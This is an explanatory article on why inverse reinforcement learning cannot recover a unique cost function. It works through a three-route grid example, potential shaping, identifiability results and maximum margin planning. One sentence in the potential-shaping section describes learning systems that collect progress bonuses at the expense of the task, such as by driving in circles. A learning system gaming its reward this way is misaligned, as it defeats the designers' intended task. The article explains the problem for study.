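# Why inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover a unique cost function

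## Learning a cost function from an expert's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to minimise or maximise from their behaviour. In ordinary planning, an engineer writes down a cost function, such as so much per minute plus so much per litre of fuel, and a computer finds the behaviour with the lowest total. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher records the behaviour of an expert, who may be a human driver, a foraging animal or an existing piece of control software, and an algorithm then looks for a cost function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. Usually there are many such functions, and they can differ sharply in what they penalise and how heavily.

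People infer costs from an expert's choices because costs are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might start by giving +1 to any action that narrows the speed difference between the merging car and the car already in the lane, and −1 to any action that widens it. But the merging car must also keep a safe gap behind one car and in front of another, so the designer has to add more terms and weight each one against the rest. Recordings of drivers on entry ramps already exist, and those drivers have already settled the trade-offs. In an early success that Arora and Doshi recount, researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the learned reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.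 Parr (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle. He is more doubtful about finance, where the costs are already grounded in something real and there is less reason to infer them.

### States, costs and features

Most of the literature describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on the action taken. Picture a robot crossing a field of square cells. Apart from the cost, the MDP has four parts:

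- a set of states (here, the cell the robot is in);
- a set of actions (drive north, south, east or west);
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action (on firm ground "north" always leads to the next cell north; in mud it might do so nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was);
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks costs that fall later (with $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 10 two steps from now counts as $10 \times 0.81 = 8.1$).

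A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, such as "drive east until the road ends, then north". If each action has only one possible result, following a policy from a fixed start produces a single route, so "policy" and "route" mean nearly the same thing in route planning. The cost is the number the planner minimises, and a reward is that number with its sign reversed, so a cost of 3 for entering a grass cell is a reward of −3. Most papers in this field use rewards, but route planning is easier to follow in costs. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a lower expected total discounted cost.

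Learning a separate cost for each state and action from a few demonstrations is difficult, so researchers commonly assume that the cost is a weighted sum of a few features. A feature is a measurable property of a state or action, such as a number that is 1 if the cell is water and 0 otherwise. The vector $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the weight vector $w$ holds the cost per unit of each feature. The cost of one step is then $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If water has a weight of 10, a water cell adds 10 to the cost.

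The weights stay the same along the whole route, which means they can come out of the sum. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, give the derivation for rewards, and it carries over to costs unchanged:

$$\text{cost of } \pi \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;=\; w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

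Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the transitions, and $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's vector of feature counts, which records how much road, grass and water it accumulates. Under a linear cost, a policy's cost depends only on its feature counts and the weights. Two routes with the same counts therefore have the same cost under every weight vector, however different they look on the map, so watching the expert choose between them cannot distinguish one weight vector from another.

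### Map 1

Readers can check the later arguments by hand on a small example, Map 1, where a robot must get from a start to a goal by one of three routes. A road cell costs 1, a grass cell 3 and a water cell 10, so the true weight vector, in the order (road, grass, water), is (1, 3, 10). Not counting the start and goal, the routes share no cells. Moves are deterministic, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

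| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Water cells | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 21 |

The expert takes E, which is the longest of the three in cells and the cheapest in cost.

In the inverse problem, an algorithm receives the environment (states, actions, transitions and discount), the features of every cell and a record of what the expert did, and it has to return a cost function. On Map 1, it is given the three routes, their terrain and the fact that the expert went by E, but not the numbers 1, 3 and 10 in the last column. In the standard version that Arora and Doshi set out, the expert follows an optimal policy and the learner observes each trajectory perfectly. The task is to find the reward that "best explains" the observations, and most of the difficulty is in defining "best".

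When there are several recordings, the algorithm averages their feature counts. An expert who took E nine times and A once would have average counts of (5.4, 0.3, 0). That expert is no longer strictly optimal under the true weights, since A costs 3 more than E. Real experts often behave like this, and a method that requires perfect optimality may find no useful weights for them.

### Three uses for a learned cost

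Whether a learned cost function is good enough depends on its intended use. Suppose an algorithm learns from Map 1 and returns (1, 10, 3), with the correct weights of grass and water swapped. Under these weights E costs 6, A costs 30 and B costs 7. E is still the lowest-cost route, so the weights fit everything the expert did.

If the aim is to imitate the expert here, on Map 1, nothing has gone wrong. A robot that plans with (1, 10, 3) drives along E just as the expert did, and pays the same true cost. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around this leniency. They model the expert as trying to maximise a linear reward with unknown weights. As Gammelli and colleagues present the method, the learner looks for a policy whose feature counts lie close to the expert's, and a short inequality shows why that suffices:

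$$|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,| \;\le\; \|w\|\;\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|.$$

The left side is the difference in cost between the learner's policy $\pi$ and the expert's policy $\pi_E$. On the right, $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector, and the other factor is the distance between the two policies' feature counts. If the true weights have length at most 1, which we can ensure by choosing the units of cost, and the feature counts are at most 0.01 apart, then the costs differ by at most 0.01, whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without learning which cost function the expert was minimising.

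Behaviour cloning imitates an expert without using a cost function. It trains a model to map states directly to the expert's actions, as one would train an image classifier. Gammelli and colleagues explain that small errors carry the robot into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy, and the errors then compound. A cost function at least gives the planner a basis for choosing actions in those states.

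A learned cost function is meant to help a robot plan in places the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to drive across a city quickly after seeing some expert routes. If it copies turns ("go right at this junction"), it won't know what to do at the first junction the expert never reached. But it can look for suitable roads anywhere if it learns that the expert favours higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue more generally that a slight change in the environment, even in how noisy the transitions are, can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Russell, who call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

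That is surely right about the true reward, but much less clearly right about a learned one. For example, the robot might move from Map 1 to a field with only two routes across, one over two grass cells and the other through three water cells. The true costs of these routes are 6 and 30. The weights (1, 10, 3), which gave perfect imitation on Map 1, put the costs at 20 and 9, so the robot goes through the water at a true cost of 30, while the expert would have taken the grass at a cost of 6.

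The planner does not need exact weights for this purpose either. Any weights that gave two grass cells a lower total cost than three water cells would have worked on that field, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which route has the lowest cost. The planner needs to rank correctly only the routes it will encounter, and how hard that is depends on where it goes. Jiang and Singh, with a co-author at Google, formalize this problem as repeated inverse reinforcement learning. An agent performs a sequence of tasks for a human, who provides a demonstration each time the agent surprises them by acting suboptimally. The goal is to keep the number of surprises small.

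Explaining what the expert cares about is the most demanding use of a learned cost function, because the weights themselves are the result. Suppose someone wants to report that the expert minds water more than grass, or that one cell of water is as bad as ten cells of road. The weights (1, 10, 3) get the first statement backwards and the second wrong by more than a factor of three. A robot can plan well even if its learned weights are wrong. Both (1, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 400) fit the expert's choice on Map 1, and a robot that works only on dry land will choose the same routes with either, so even years of faultless driving would be no evidence of how much the expert minds water.

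From early on, one aim of inverse reinforcement learning was to explain behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two reasons to study the problem: acquiring skilled behaviour by apprenticeship, and "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system". Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and songbird vocalisations as examples of the second. Work on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, shares this aim. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, adapts the method to value alignment.

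How to score an algorithm's answer also depends on which of these uses it is meant for. Arora and Doshi reject a direct comparison of learned and true rewards, because two rewards can differ in their numbers and still lead to the same optimal policy. They are also wary of counting the states in which two policies disagree, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task while barely changing the count. They settle on the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the policy that the learned reward produces, with both values computed *under the true reward*. In cost terms, the weights (1, 10, 3) have an error of 0 on Map 1 and 24 on the field with two crossings. This error is a sensible score for imitation, and for planning if it is computed in the new places. It doesn't suit explanation, because it can be zero even when the learned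 costs of grass and water are swapped. It also requires the true reward, which a researcher has in a simulation but almost never has for a living expert.

### From control theory to machine learning

Control engineers worked on the inverse problem decades before it acquired its present name. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) set out to find all the performance indices (cost functions, in the terms used here) for which a given control law is optimal, without assuming that there would be only one. His complete analysis was limited to linear systems that do not change over time, with a linear control law, measurable states, quadratic costs with constant coefficients and a single control input. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) then showed that if the quadratic cost may include a term that multiplies state by control, every linear system with nondynamic feedback (roughly,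 control that reacts to the present state and keeps no memory) is optimal for some cost of that kind. We therefore learn nothing about such a controller from knowing only that it minimises some cost of this kind.

Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998, with models of human and animal behaviour among the applications he had in mind. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit him with observing that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about the optimal behaviour, while Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell's paper of 2000. In that paper, Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal in an MDP. They also offered three algorithms, two for a policy known in full and one for a policy known only through a finite set of recorded trajectories. In every case they found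 that a large set of rewards fits the observed policy, a problem they named degeneracy. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. On Map 1 this is the weight vector (0, 0, 0). All three routes, including E, then cost nothing, so these weights fit the expert's choice but would have fit wading through B equally well. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards that set the expert's policy as far apart as possible from the alternatives. Maximum margin planning used this idea in 2006 to choose one cost among the many that fit.

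## The set of costs that make the same behaviour optimal

A planner only has to find the cheapest route, so a weight vector affects its choice only through which routes come out cheaper than which others. Write $f(\text{route})$ for a route's feature counts. On Map 1, the expert's route E is a cheapest route exactly when

$$w\cdot\big(f(\text{route})-f(E)\big)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every available route.}$$

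The left side is the extra cost of taking the alternative. Its sign settles the planner's choice, and its size plays no part. The counts of A differ from those of E by (−6, 3, 0) and the counts of B differ by (−5, 0, 2), which gives two inequalities:

$$-6\,w_{\text{road}}+3\,w_{\text{grass}}\ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_{\text{grass}}\ge 2\,w_{\text{road}}, \qquad -5\,w_{\text{road}}+2\,w_{\text{water}}\ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_{\text{water}}\ge 2.5\,w_{\text{road}}.$$

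The expert's choice reveals this about the weights and nothing else. Each inequality compares a terrain with road, and neither compares grass with water. The consistent set, meaning all the weight vectors under which E is optimal, therefore has some strange members:

| Weights (road, grass, water) | Cost of E | Cost of A | Cost of B | Is E cheapest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 10), the true weights | 6 | 9 | 21 | yes |
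| (1, 2.1, 2.6) | 6 | 6.3 | 6.2 | yes |
| (1, 100, 3) | 6 | 300 | 7 | yes |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −6 | −3 | −3 | yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3 | no |

The weights (1, 100, 3) give grass a far higher weight than water, the reverse of the truth. With (−1, −1, −1), every sign is wrong, and the expert enjoys driving over any terrain and takes E because it is the longest route. A researcher can exclude these negative weights by requiring positive ones, and often should, but that requirement comes from the researcher's own knowledge of robots and fields. The demonstration does exclude (1, 1, 1), because an expert who only wanted to cross few cells would not have taken E.

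Geometrically, each inequality keeps the half of weight space on one side of a plane through the origin. Together, the inequalities leave a convex cone. It is a cone because multiplying a consistent weight vector by a positive number gives another consistent vector, and it is convex because any weighted average of two consistent vectors is also consistent. For example, the midpoint of (1, 2.1, 2.6) and (1, 100, 3) is (1, 51.05, 2.8), where E still costs 6, compared with 153.15 for A and 6.6 for B. The zero vector always belongs to the cone because it turns every inequality into $0\ge 0$. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a lower and upper bound on every reward, which reduces the cone to a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. This makes the set easier to compute with but still doesn't identify a unique cost function.

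### The same condition for a whole policy

Three routes are easy to list, but a decision process with random transitions may have too many policies to check one by one. Ng and Russell found a condition for optimality that needs only one comparison per state and action.

Suppose the process has finitely many states, the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, and the learner knows the expert's policy $\pi$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the square table whose row $s$ holds the probabilities of each next state after action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the table that takes each row from the action the expert would choose there. The value $V(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward. It consists of the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, which is the Bellman equation:

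$$V = R+\gamma P_\pi V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. It equals the sum $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots$, so its entries are expected numbers of visits to each state, with later visits discounted.

Now let the expert deviate once, taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then going back to $\pi$. The deviation is worth $R(s)+\gamma(P_aV)(s)$, while staying with the policy is worth $R(s)+\gamma(P_\pi V)(s)$. A policy is optimal exactly when no such single deviation improves on it in any state. The term $R(s)$ stands on both sides and cancels, a step that lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, and the factor $\gamma$ divides out. What remains is $P_\pi V\ge P_aV$, and putting in the formula for $V$ gives

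$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every action } a,$$

read row by row. For costs the inequality points the other way. Everything in it except $R$ is known, so it is again a list of linear inequalities with zero on the right, and its solutions again form a convex cone that contains zero.

A robot has two states, a yard and a shed, and two actions, stay and switch, with $\gamma=0.9$. The expert goes to the shed and stays there. The shed is then worth $10R_{\text{shed}}$, because $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, and the yard is worth $R_{\text{yard}}+9R_{\text{shed}}$. In either state, the expert's action is optimal exactly when $10R_{\text{shed}}\ge R_{\text{yard}}+9R_{\text{shed}}$, which simplifies to $R_{\text{shed}}\ge R_{\text{yard}}$. So even the complete, error-free policy establishes only that a step in the yard costs at least as much as a step in the shed. Yard and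 shed costs of (3, 1), (1000, 1) and (−1, −4) all satisfy this condition.

Restricting rewards to states rules out many cost functions that make the same behaviour optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and its version of the condition gives a way to construct such cost functions. Any cost-to-go can be assigned to each state. The expert's action must then cost exactly the current state's cost-to-go minus the discounted expected cost-to-go of the next state, and every other action must cost more than the same difference calculated for that action. Each choice of cost-to-go gives another cost function with the same optimal policy. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost-to-go of 50 in the yard and 20 in the shed,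 moving from yard to shed must cost $50-0.9\times20=32$, and staying in the shed must cost $20-0.9\times20=2$. Staying in the yard may cost anything above $50-0.9\times50=5$, and leaving the shed may cost anything above $20-0.9\times50=-25$. The robot could therefore earn 24 each time it left the shed, and staying there would still be optimal.

### Where the freedom comes from

Several quite different things widen the consistent set, and they differ in how much harm they do.

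Positive scaling, such as replacing (1, 3, 10) with (10, 30, 100), is the mildest change, because it only changes the units of cost. But people who want to explain behaviour cannot compare the sizes of weights between experts. If one expert's learned weights are (1, 3, 10) and another's are (2, 6, 20), we cannot tell which of them minds water more, because each set could be multiplied by any positive number.

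Potential shaping is less obvious. Attach a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and add to the cost of each step the change in potential across it:

$$c'(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

On Map 1, $\gamma$ is 1, so the intermediate potentials cancel and the additions along any route sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. With a potential of 0 at the start and 5 at the goal, the route costs go from 6, 9 and 21 to 11, 14 and 26, and the gaps between them are unchanged. The intermediate potentials can take any value. If the third cell of E has a potential of 100 and the rest of that route has 0, entering the third cell costs 101 and entering the fourth costs −99. A reader who saw only those two costs would conclude that the expert strongly dislikes the third cell and strongly likes the fourth, and the expert's behaviour would offer no evidence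 against that conclusion.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reaches the same result from the problem of designing rewards. Engineers often give a learning system extra rewards for progress to speed up learning, but the system sometimes learns to collect them at the expense of the task. For example, a bonus for entering some cell, with no matching penalty for leaving it, can reward driving in circles. Potential-based bonuses avoid this because a circle ends at the potential where it began. The paper also shows that any other transformation, except positive scaling, may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless one assumes more about the decision process. Engineers can add potential-based bonuses without changing the optimal policy, but for the same reason, inverse reinforcement learning cannot detect such bonuses by observing an optimal policy.

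With discounting, a nonzero potential at the goal can change the gap between two routes' totals. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping shifts the total for a stretch of $n$ steps by $\gamma^n\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(\text{start})$. If $\gamma$ were 0.9 on Map 1, a goal potential of 5 would add 2.39 to E, which reaches the goal on its seventh move, and 3.28 to A, which reaches it on its fourth. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero at terminal states, where the process stops. The potential of 5 was harmless above only because Map 1 has no discounting and all its routes share a start and a goal.

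Amin and Singh prove that adding the same number to the reward of every state never changes the optimal policies, for any transition probabilities and any discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. In their setting the process goes on forever, so a constant $k$ per step adds $k/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state under every policy. The result does not hold for route planning, where routes can cross different numbers of cells. Adding 2 to the cost of every cell on Map 1 changes the weights to (3, 5, 12). E then costs 18, A costs 15 and B costs 27, so the planner switches from E to A. E crosses six cells and A crosses three, so the change adds 12 to the cost of E and only 6 to the cost of A.

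Even with discounting, adding a constant to the cost of every cell can change which route is optimal. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no costs after arrival, E costs 4.69 and A costs 8.13 under the true weights. Adding 2 per cell raises these to 14.06 and 13.55, so A again has the lower cost. The constant is sure to leave the optimal route unchanged only if the robot also incurs a cost of 2 for every step it stays at the goal, forever. Each route then costs exactly 20 more, and the gap stays at 3.44. Skalse and colleagues note that a constant potential $k$ adds $(\gamma-1)k$ to every step, so in a discounted process without terminal states an added constant is a special case of potential shaping. Readers who see a reward described as known "up to scale and a constant" should therefore check whether the task ends.

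A feature's weight doesn't affect which route is optimal if every route contains the same amount of that feature. If all three routes on Map 1 passed through the same toll gate just before the goal, the gate could have a weight of 1,000 or −1,000 and E would still have the lowest cost. The weight for sand has no effect either, because none of the routes contain sand. A sand weight learned from Map 1 would reflect only how the algorithm chooses among weights that fit equally well.

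A combination of features can also add up to the same total on every route, which is harder to notice. On Map 1, the weights (1, 2, 2.5) give all three routes a cost of 6, so adding any multiple of them to another weight vector changes the cost of every route by the same amount. Subtracting them twice from the true weights gives (−1, −1, 5), with route costs of −6, −3 and 9. The second and third routes still cost 3 and 15 more than the first, as they do under the true weights, but road and grass now have negative costs, which implies that the expert likes them. A researcher who checked the features one at a time would see nothing wrong, because no terrain is missing from the map and the counts of each terrain vary between routes.

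The remaining freedom comes from slack in the inequalities. Under the true weights, E costs 3 less than A and 15 less than B, but it stays optimal as long as neither costs less than E. The grass weight can fall from 3 to 2 before A ties with E, and it can rise without limit. The water weight can fall from 10 to 2.5 before B ties with E. This slack allows the weights (1, 100, 3). Unlike scaling or shaping, it can also reorder the routes that the expert rejected. B costs more than A under the true weights but far less than A under (1, 100, 3). I think this slack is likely to cause most of the damage in practice, since a planner that moves to a new map may well have to choose directly between grass and water.

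### Ambiguity in every environment, and ambiguity only here

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Choosing between equivalent rewards is a matter of notation, which they call representational unidentifiability. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two rewards both make the observed behaviour optimal in this environment but would produce different optimal policies in another.

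A maze illustrates the experimental kind of unidentifiability. An agent takes a shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may also give a small reward, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations predict the same moves in every square. The experimenter can distinguish them only by moving the walls, which reveals that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

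For rewards on states in a process that never ends, Amin and Singh prove that the representational kind of ambiguity consists only of scaling the rewards and adding a constant. Each equivalence class then has a standard member, which they find by shifting and scaling the rewards until the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The theorem on potential shaping allows a different potential in every state because it covers rewards that can depend on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. A shaping term usually depends on both, so it can't be written as a reward on single states. If the environment may be anything at all, only a constant potential gives a term that can.

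On Map 1, the weights (10, 30, 100) differ from the true weights only in representation. The weights (1, 100, 3) differ experimentally. So do the weights (−1, −1, 5), although these reproduce every gap on the map. A planner with a road weight of −1 chooses a nine-cell road over a four-cell one.

Amin and Singh list the zero reward with the representational cases because no number of experiments can refute it. An agent that cares about nothing may do anything, including whatever the expert did. But the zero reward isn't equivalent to the true reward in their own sense, since it makes every policy optimal. They therefore change the definition of success so that an algorithm must find the right class whenever the true reward is not constant, and may return anything when it is. Some such concession is unavoidable, because an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would misclassify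 some agent with real preferences who happened to behave in the same way.

Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability superficial, which is right for planning but slightly understates its importance for explanation. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (−4, −3, −2, −1) belong to the same class, so in a never-ending task behaviour can show that an expert prefers one state to another, but not that the expert likes either.

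### How the ambiguity depends on the data

So far the learner has watched an expert who makes no mistakes. Other kinds of data leave other sets of costs open, and Skalse and colleagues work out which. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data, in unlimited quantity. Two rewards with the same output are indistinguishable from that source. They treat an application as a function $g$ too, for instance the function that turns a reward into an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for the application if

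$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2),$$

that is, if every pair of rewards the data cannot separate would lead to the same result in use. Their catalogue assumes a discounted process and a fixed environment. In terms of costs, its main entries are these:

| What the learner observes, without limit | What can still change in the cost |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour, down to a single step | Only the costs of impossible steps |
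| The exact total cost of every full trajectory from the start | Potential shaping with potential 0 at the start; costs of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons between full trajectories | Potential shaping with one common potential for all starting states; costs of unreachable steps |
| Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | The same, and positive scaling |
| The policy of a noisily rational expert | Any potential shaping; redistribution between the possible results of an action |
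| The policy of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Trajectories of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |

The entries for an optimal expert assume that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action it never takes must be strictly worse. On Map 1, this changes "at least" to "more than" in both inequalities, which excludes the zero vector and (1, 2, 2.5) because all the routes tie under each. Skalse and colleagues admit that the assumption may be demanding, but without it the set includes the zero vector again.

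Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour if the noise has the right form. On Map 1, E is 3 cheaper than A. A perfect expert would take E every time however large the gap was, so a learner couldn't infer its size. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with a probability that falls exponentially as its cost rises. With the noise parameter $\beta$ set to 1, the expert picks a route with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, and so takes E about 20 times as often as A, since $e^3\approx 20.1$. A learner who sees that ratio can take its logarithm to recover the gap of 3.

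With both gaps known, the inequalities become the equations $w_{\text{grass}}=1+2w_{\text{road}}$ and $w_{\text{water}}=7.5+2.5w_{\text{road}}$, which reduce the cone to a line. The true weights lie on this line, and so do (0, 1, 7.5) and (−1, −1, 5), because moving along it adds the same amount to every route's cost and so leaves the gaps unchanged.

That calculation relies heavily on unlimited data. B costs 15 more than E, and $e^{15}$ is about 3.3 million, so the expert wades through the water roughly once for every three million trips along the road. A learner with a thousand recordings would almost certainly have none of B, and could infer only that the gap is large. The learner also needs the value of $\beta$, without which it can recover at best the ratio between the gaps, 15 to 3.

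The noise also has to be of the assumed kind. Suppose the expert takes A one time in 21 because roadworks occasionally close the road. The frequencies are the same, so the learner computes the same gap of 3, but the number has nothing to do with how much the expert minds grass. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe infinite data and assume that the learner has the right model of how the data arise, which is seldom exactly true for people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) discusses the second problem at length, mainly for people who want to explain an agent's motives rather than imitate it.

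Asking people questions can reveal information about their costs that watching them cannot. Someone who ranks all three routes on Map 1 without noise also shows that B costs at least as much as A. That excludes (1, 100, 3) and also (1, 2.1, 2.6), under which B is cheaper than A by 0.1. As long as the road weight isn't negative, the ranking forces water to cost at least as much as grass, which the expert's choice left open. The ratio of water to grass can still be far off, since (1, 4, 5.6) gives 6, 12 and 12.2, which is the right order. Exact totals would determine the weights. From 6, 9 and 21 a learner gets road as 6/6, grass as 9/3 and water as (21 − 1)/2, which are the true weights. This depends largely on the assumption of one weight per terrain. A learner that allowed every cell its own cost would still face potential shaping, with arbitrary potentials on the cells between the start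 and the goal.

Noisy comparisons of short stretches leave the least freedom, because they include the comparison of one step with no step. If a step has a reward of −3 and $\beta$ is 1, a person prefers no step about 95 per cent of the time, and the learner can recover both the sign and the size of the reward from that percentage. This again depends on the exact shape of the noise. Noise-free comparisons of the same stretches can leave much more freedom, because they rank the stretches without showing how much better one is than another.

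Trajectories of an optimal expert sit near the bottom of this ranking because they leave almost everything else about the cost function open. But an application that needs only those trajectories tolerates nearly any ambiguity, so most of the sources in the catalogue are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Skalse and colleagues name noise-free comparisons of stretches of trajectory as the exception. Such comparisons give the order of the costs but not the size of the differences between them, which a planner needs to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one.

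The reassurance applies only to that environment. When an action can have several results, and the cost may depend on the result, only the average cost affects the expert's decisions. In the earlier example of mud where driving north works nine times in ten, a cost of 2 either way has the same average as a cost of 1 for getting through and 11 for getting stuck, since $0.9\times1+0.1\times11=2$. No behaviour in this mud can therefore distinguish the two costs. In wetter mud, where the robot gets stuck half the time, the averages differ, at 2 and 6.

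Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem has no upper limit. If the old and new environments have different transition probabilities for even one state and action, then for any number, some cost function fits all the old data and has that number as its average cost in the new environment. The theorem covers any data that can be computed from the expert's long-run values for each action, including the policies of optimal and noisily rational experts. It requires costs that depend on where an action leads. If the cost depends only on the state and the action, it cannot be redistributed among outcomes, and this source of ambiguity disappears. Slack remains, as do the potentials that such a cost can still express, and a planner that learned the costs (1, 100, 3) from Map 1 can still end up in the water even if the mud does not change.

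## How maximum margin planning picks one cost function

A planner needs a single cost function, but the expert's choice on Map 1 is consistent with a cone of them. Maximum margin planning (MMP) provides a rule for choosing one member of the cone and an algorithm for finding it. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich devised it in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) for outdoor robots, whose costs engineers had been adjusting by hand.

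For E to be optimal, every other route only has to cost at least as much as E. Under MMP, an alternative must cost more than the expert's route by a margin, and the margin equals the alternative's loss, which is a designer's measure of how far it departs from what the expert did:

$$w\cdot f(\text{route})-w\cdot f(E)\;\ge\;L(\text{route})\qquad\text{for every available route.}$$

The expert's route has a loss of zero. In route planning, a natural loss is the number of cells that a route visits and the expert's route doesn't. A route that leaves E for a single cell has a loss of 1 and needs to cost only 1 more than E, while a completely different route needs a larger margin. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing the loss, so that a cell beside the expert's route counts for less than a cell far from it. Designers can use other losses, as long as a route's loss is a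 sum over its steps.

On Map 1, A and B each have three cells off E, so both have a loss of 3. The two inequalities from the expert's choice become

$$3\,w_{\text{grass}}-6\,w_{\text{road}}\ge 3,\qquad 2\,w_{\text{water}}-5\,w_{\text{road}}\ge 3.$$

### Why the margin alone selects nothing

These inequalities exclude little more than the old ones, which had zero on the right. As Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explain in *Learning to Search* (2009), if the expert's route is cheaper than an alternative by any amount, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number makes the gap as wide as we like. Under the weights (1, 100, 3), for example, B costs only 1 more than E, which misses the margin of 3. Under (3, 300, 9), B costs 3 more, which meets it, although grass still costs more than 30 times as much as water. The weights (−1, −1, −1), with every sign wrong, meet both margins without any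 scaling. Of the weights the old inequalities allowed, the margin permanently excludes only those under which E ties with another route, such as the zero vector, because a gap of zero stays zero whatever we multiply it by.

MMP therefore takes the weight vector that meets the margins with the smallest $\|w\|^2$, the sum of the squared weights. Scaling up the weights no longer helps, because it increases this sum. Equivalently, among all weight vectors of the same length, MMP picks the one that makes the gaps widest relative to the losses, which explains the name. This is a version of Ng and Russell's preference for rewards under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

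Only one vector can be the smallest. Suppose two different vectors $u$ and $v$ both met the margins and had the same, smallest possible size. Their midpoint would also meet the margins, because each inequality is linear, and its size would be

$$\Big\|\frac{u+v}{2}\Big\|^2=\frac{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}{2}-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{4},$$

which is less than the size of either. So $u$ and $v$ could not have been the smallest after all. MMP thus does return a unique cost function, and the argument for its uniqueness never mentions the cost function that the expert was minimising.

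### Map 1 solved

If the weights can take any value, the smallest vector that meets both margins on Map 1 is (−0.52, 0, 0.21). Under these weights, E has a cost of −3.10, A has a cost of 0 and B has a cost of −0.10. A reader would conclude that the expert enjoys driving on roads, doesn't care about grass and mildly dislikes water.

The road weight is negative because E has 6 more road cells than A and 5 more than B. Lowering the road weight by 1 therefore widens the gap between E and A by 6 and the gap between E and B by 5. Raising the grass weight by 1 widens only the gap with A, by 3, and raising the water weight by 1 widens only the gap with B, by 2. Maximum margin planning favors wide gaps and small weights, so it changes the road weight most. In general, the penalty on the size of the weights puts most weight on the features whose counts differ most between the expert's route and its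 closest rivals, whether or not the expert cares about those features.

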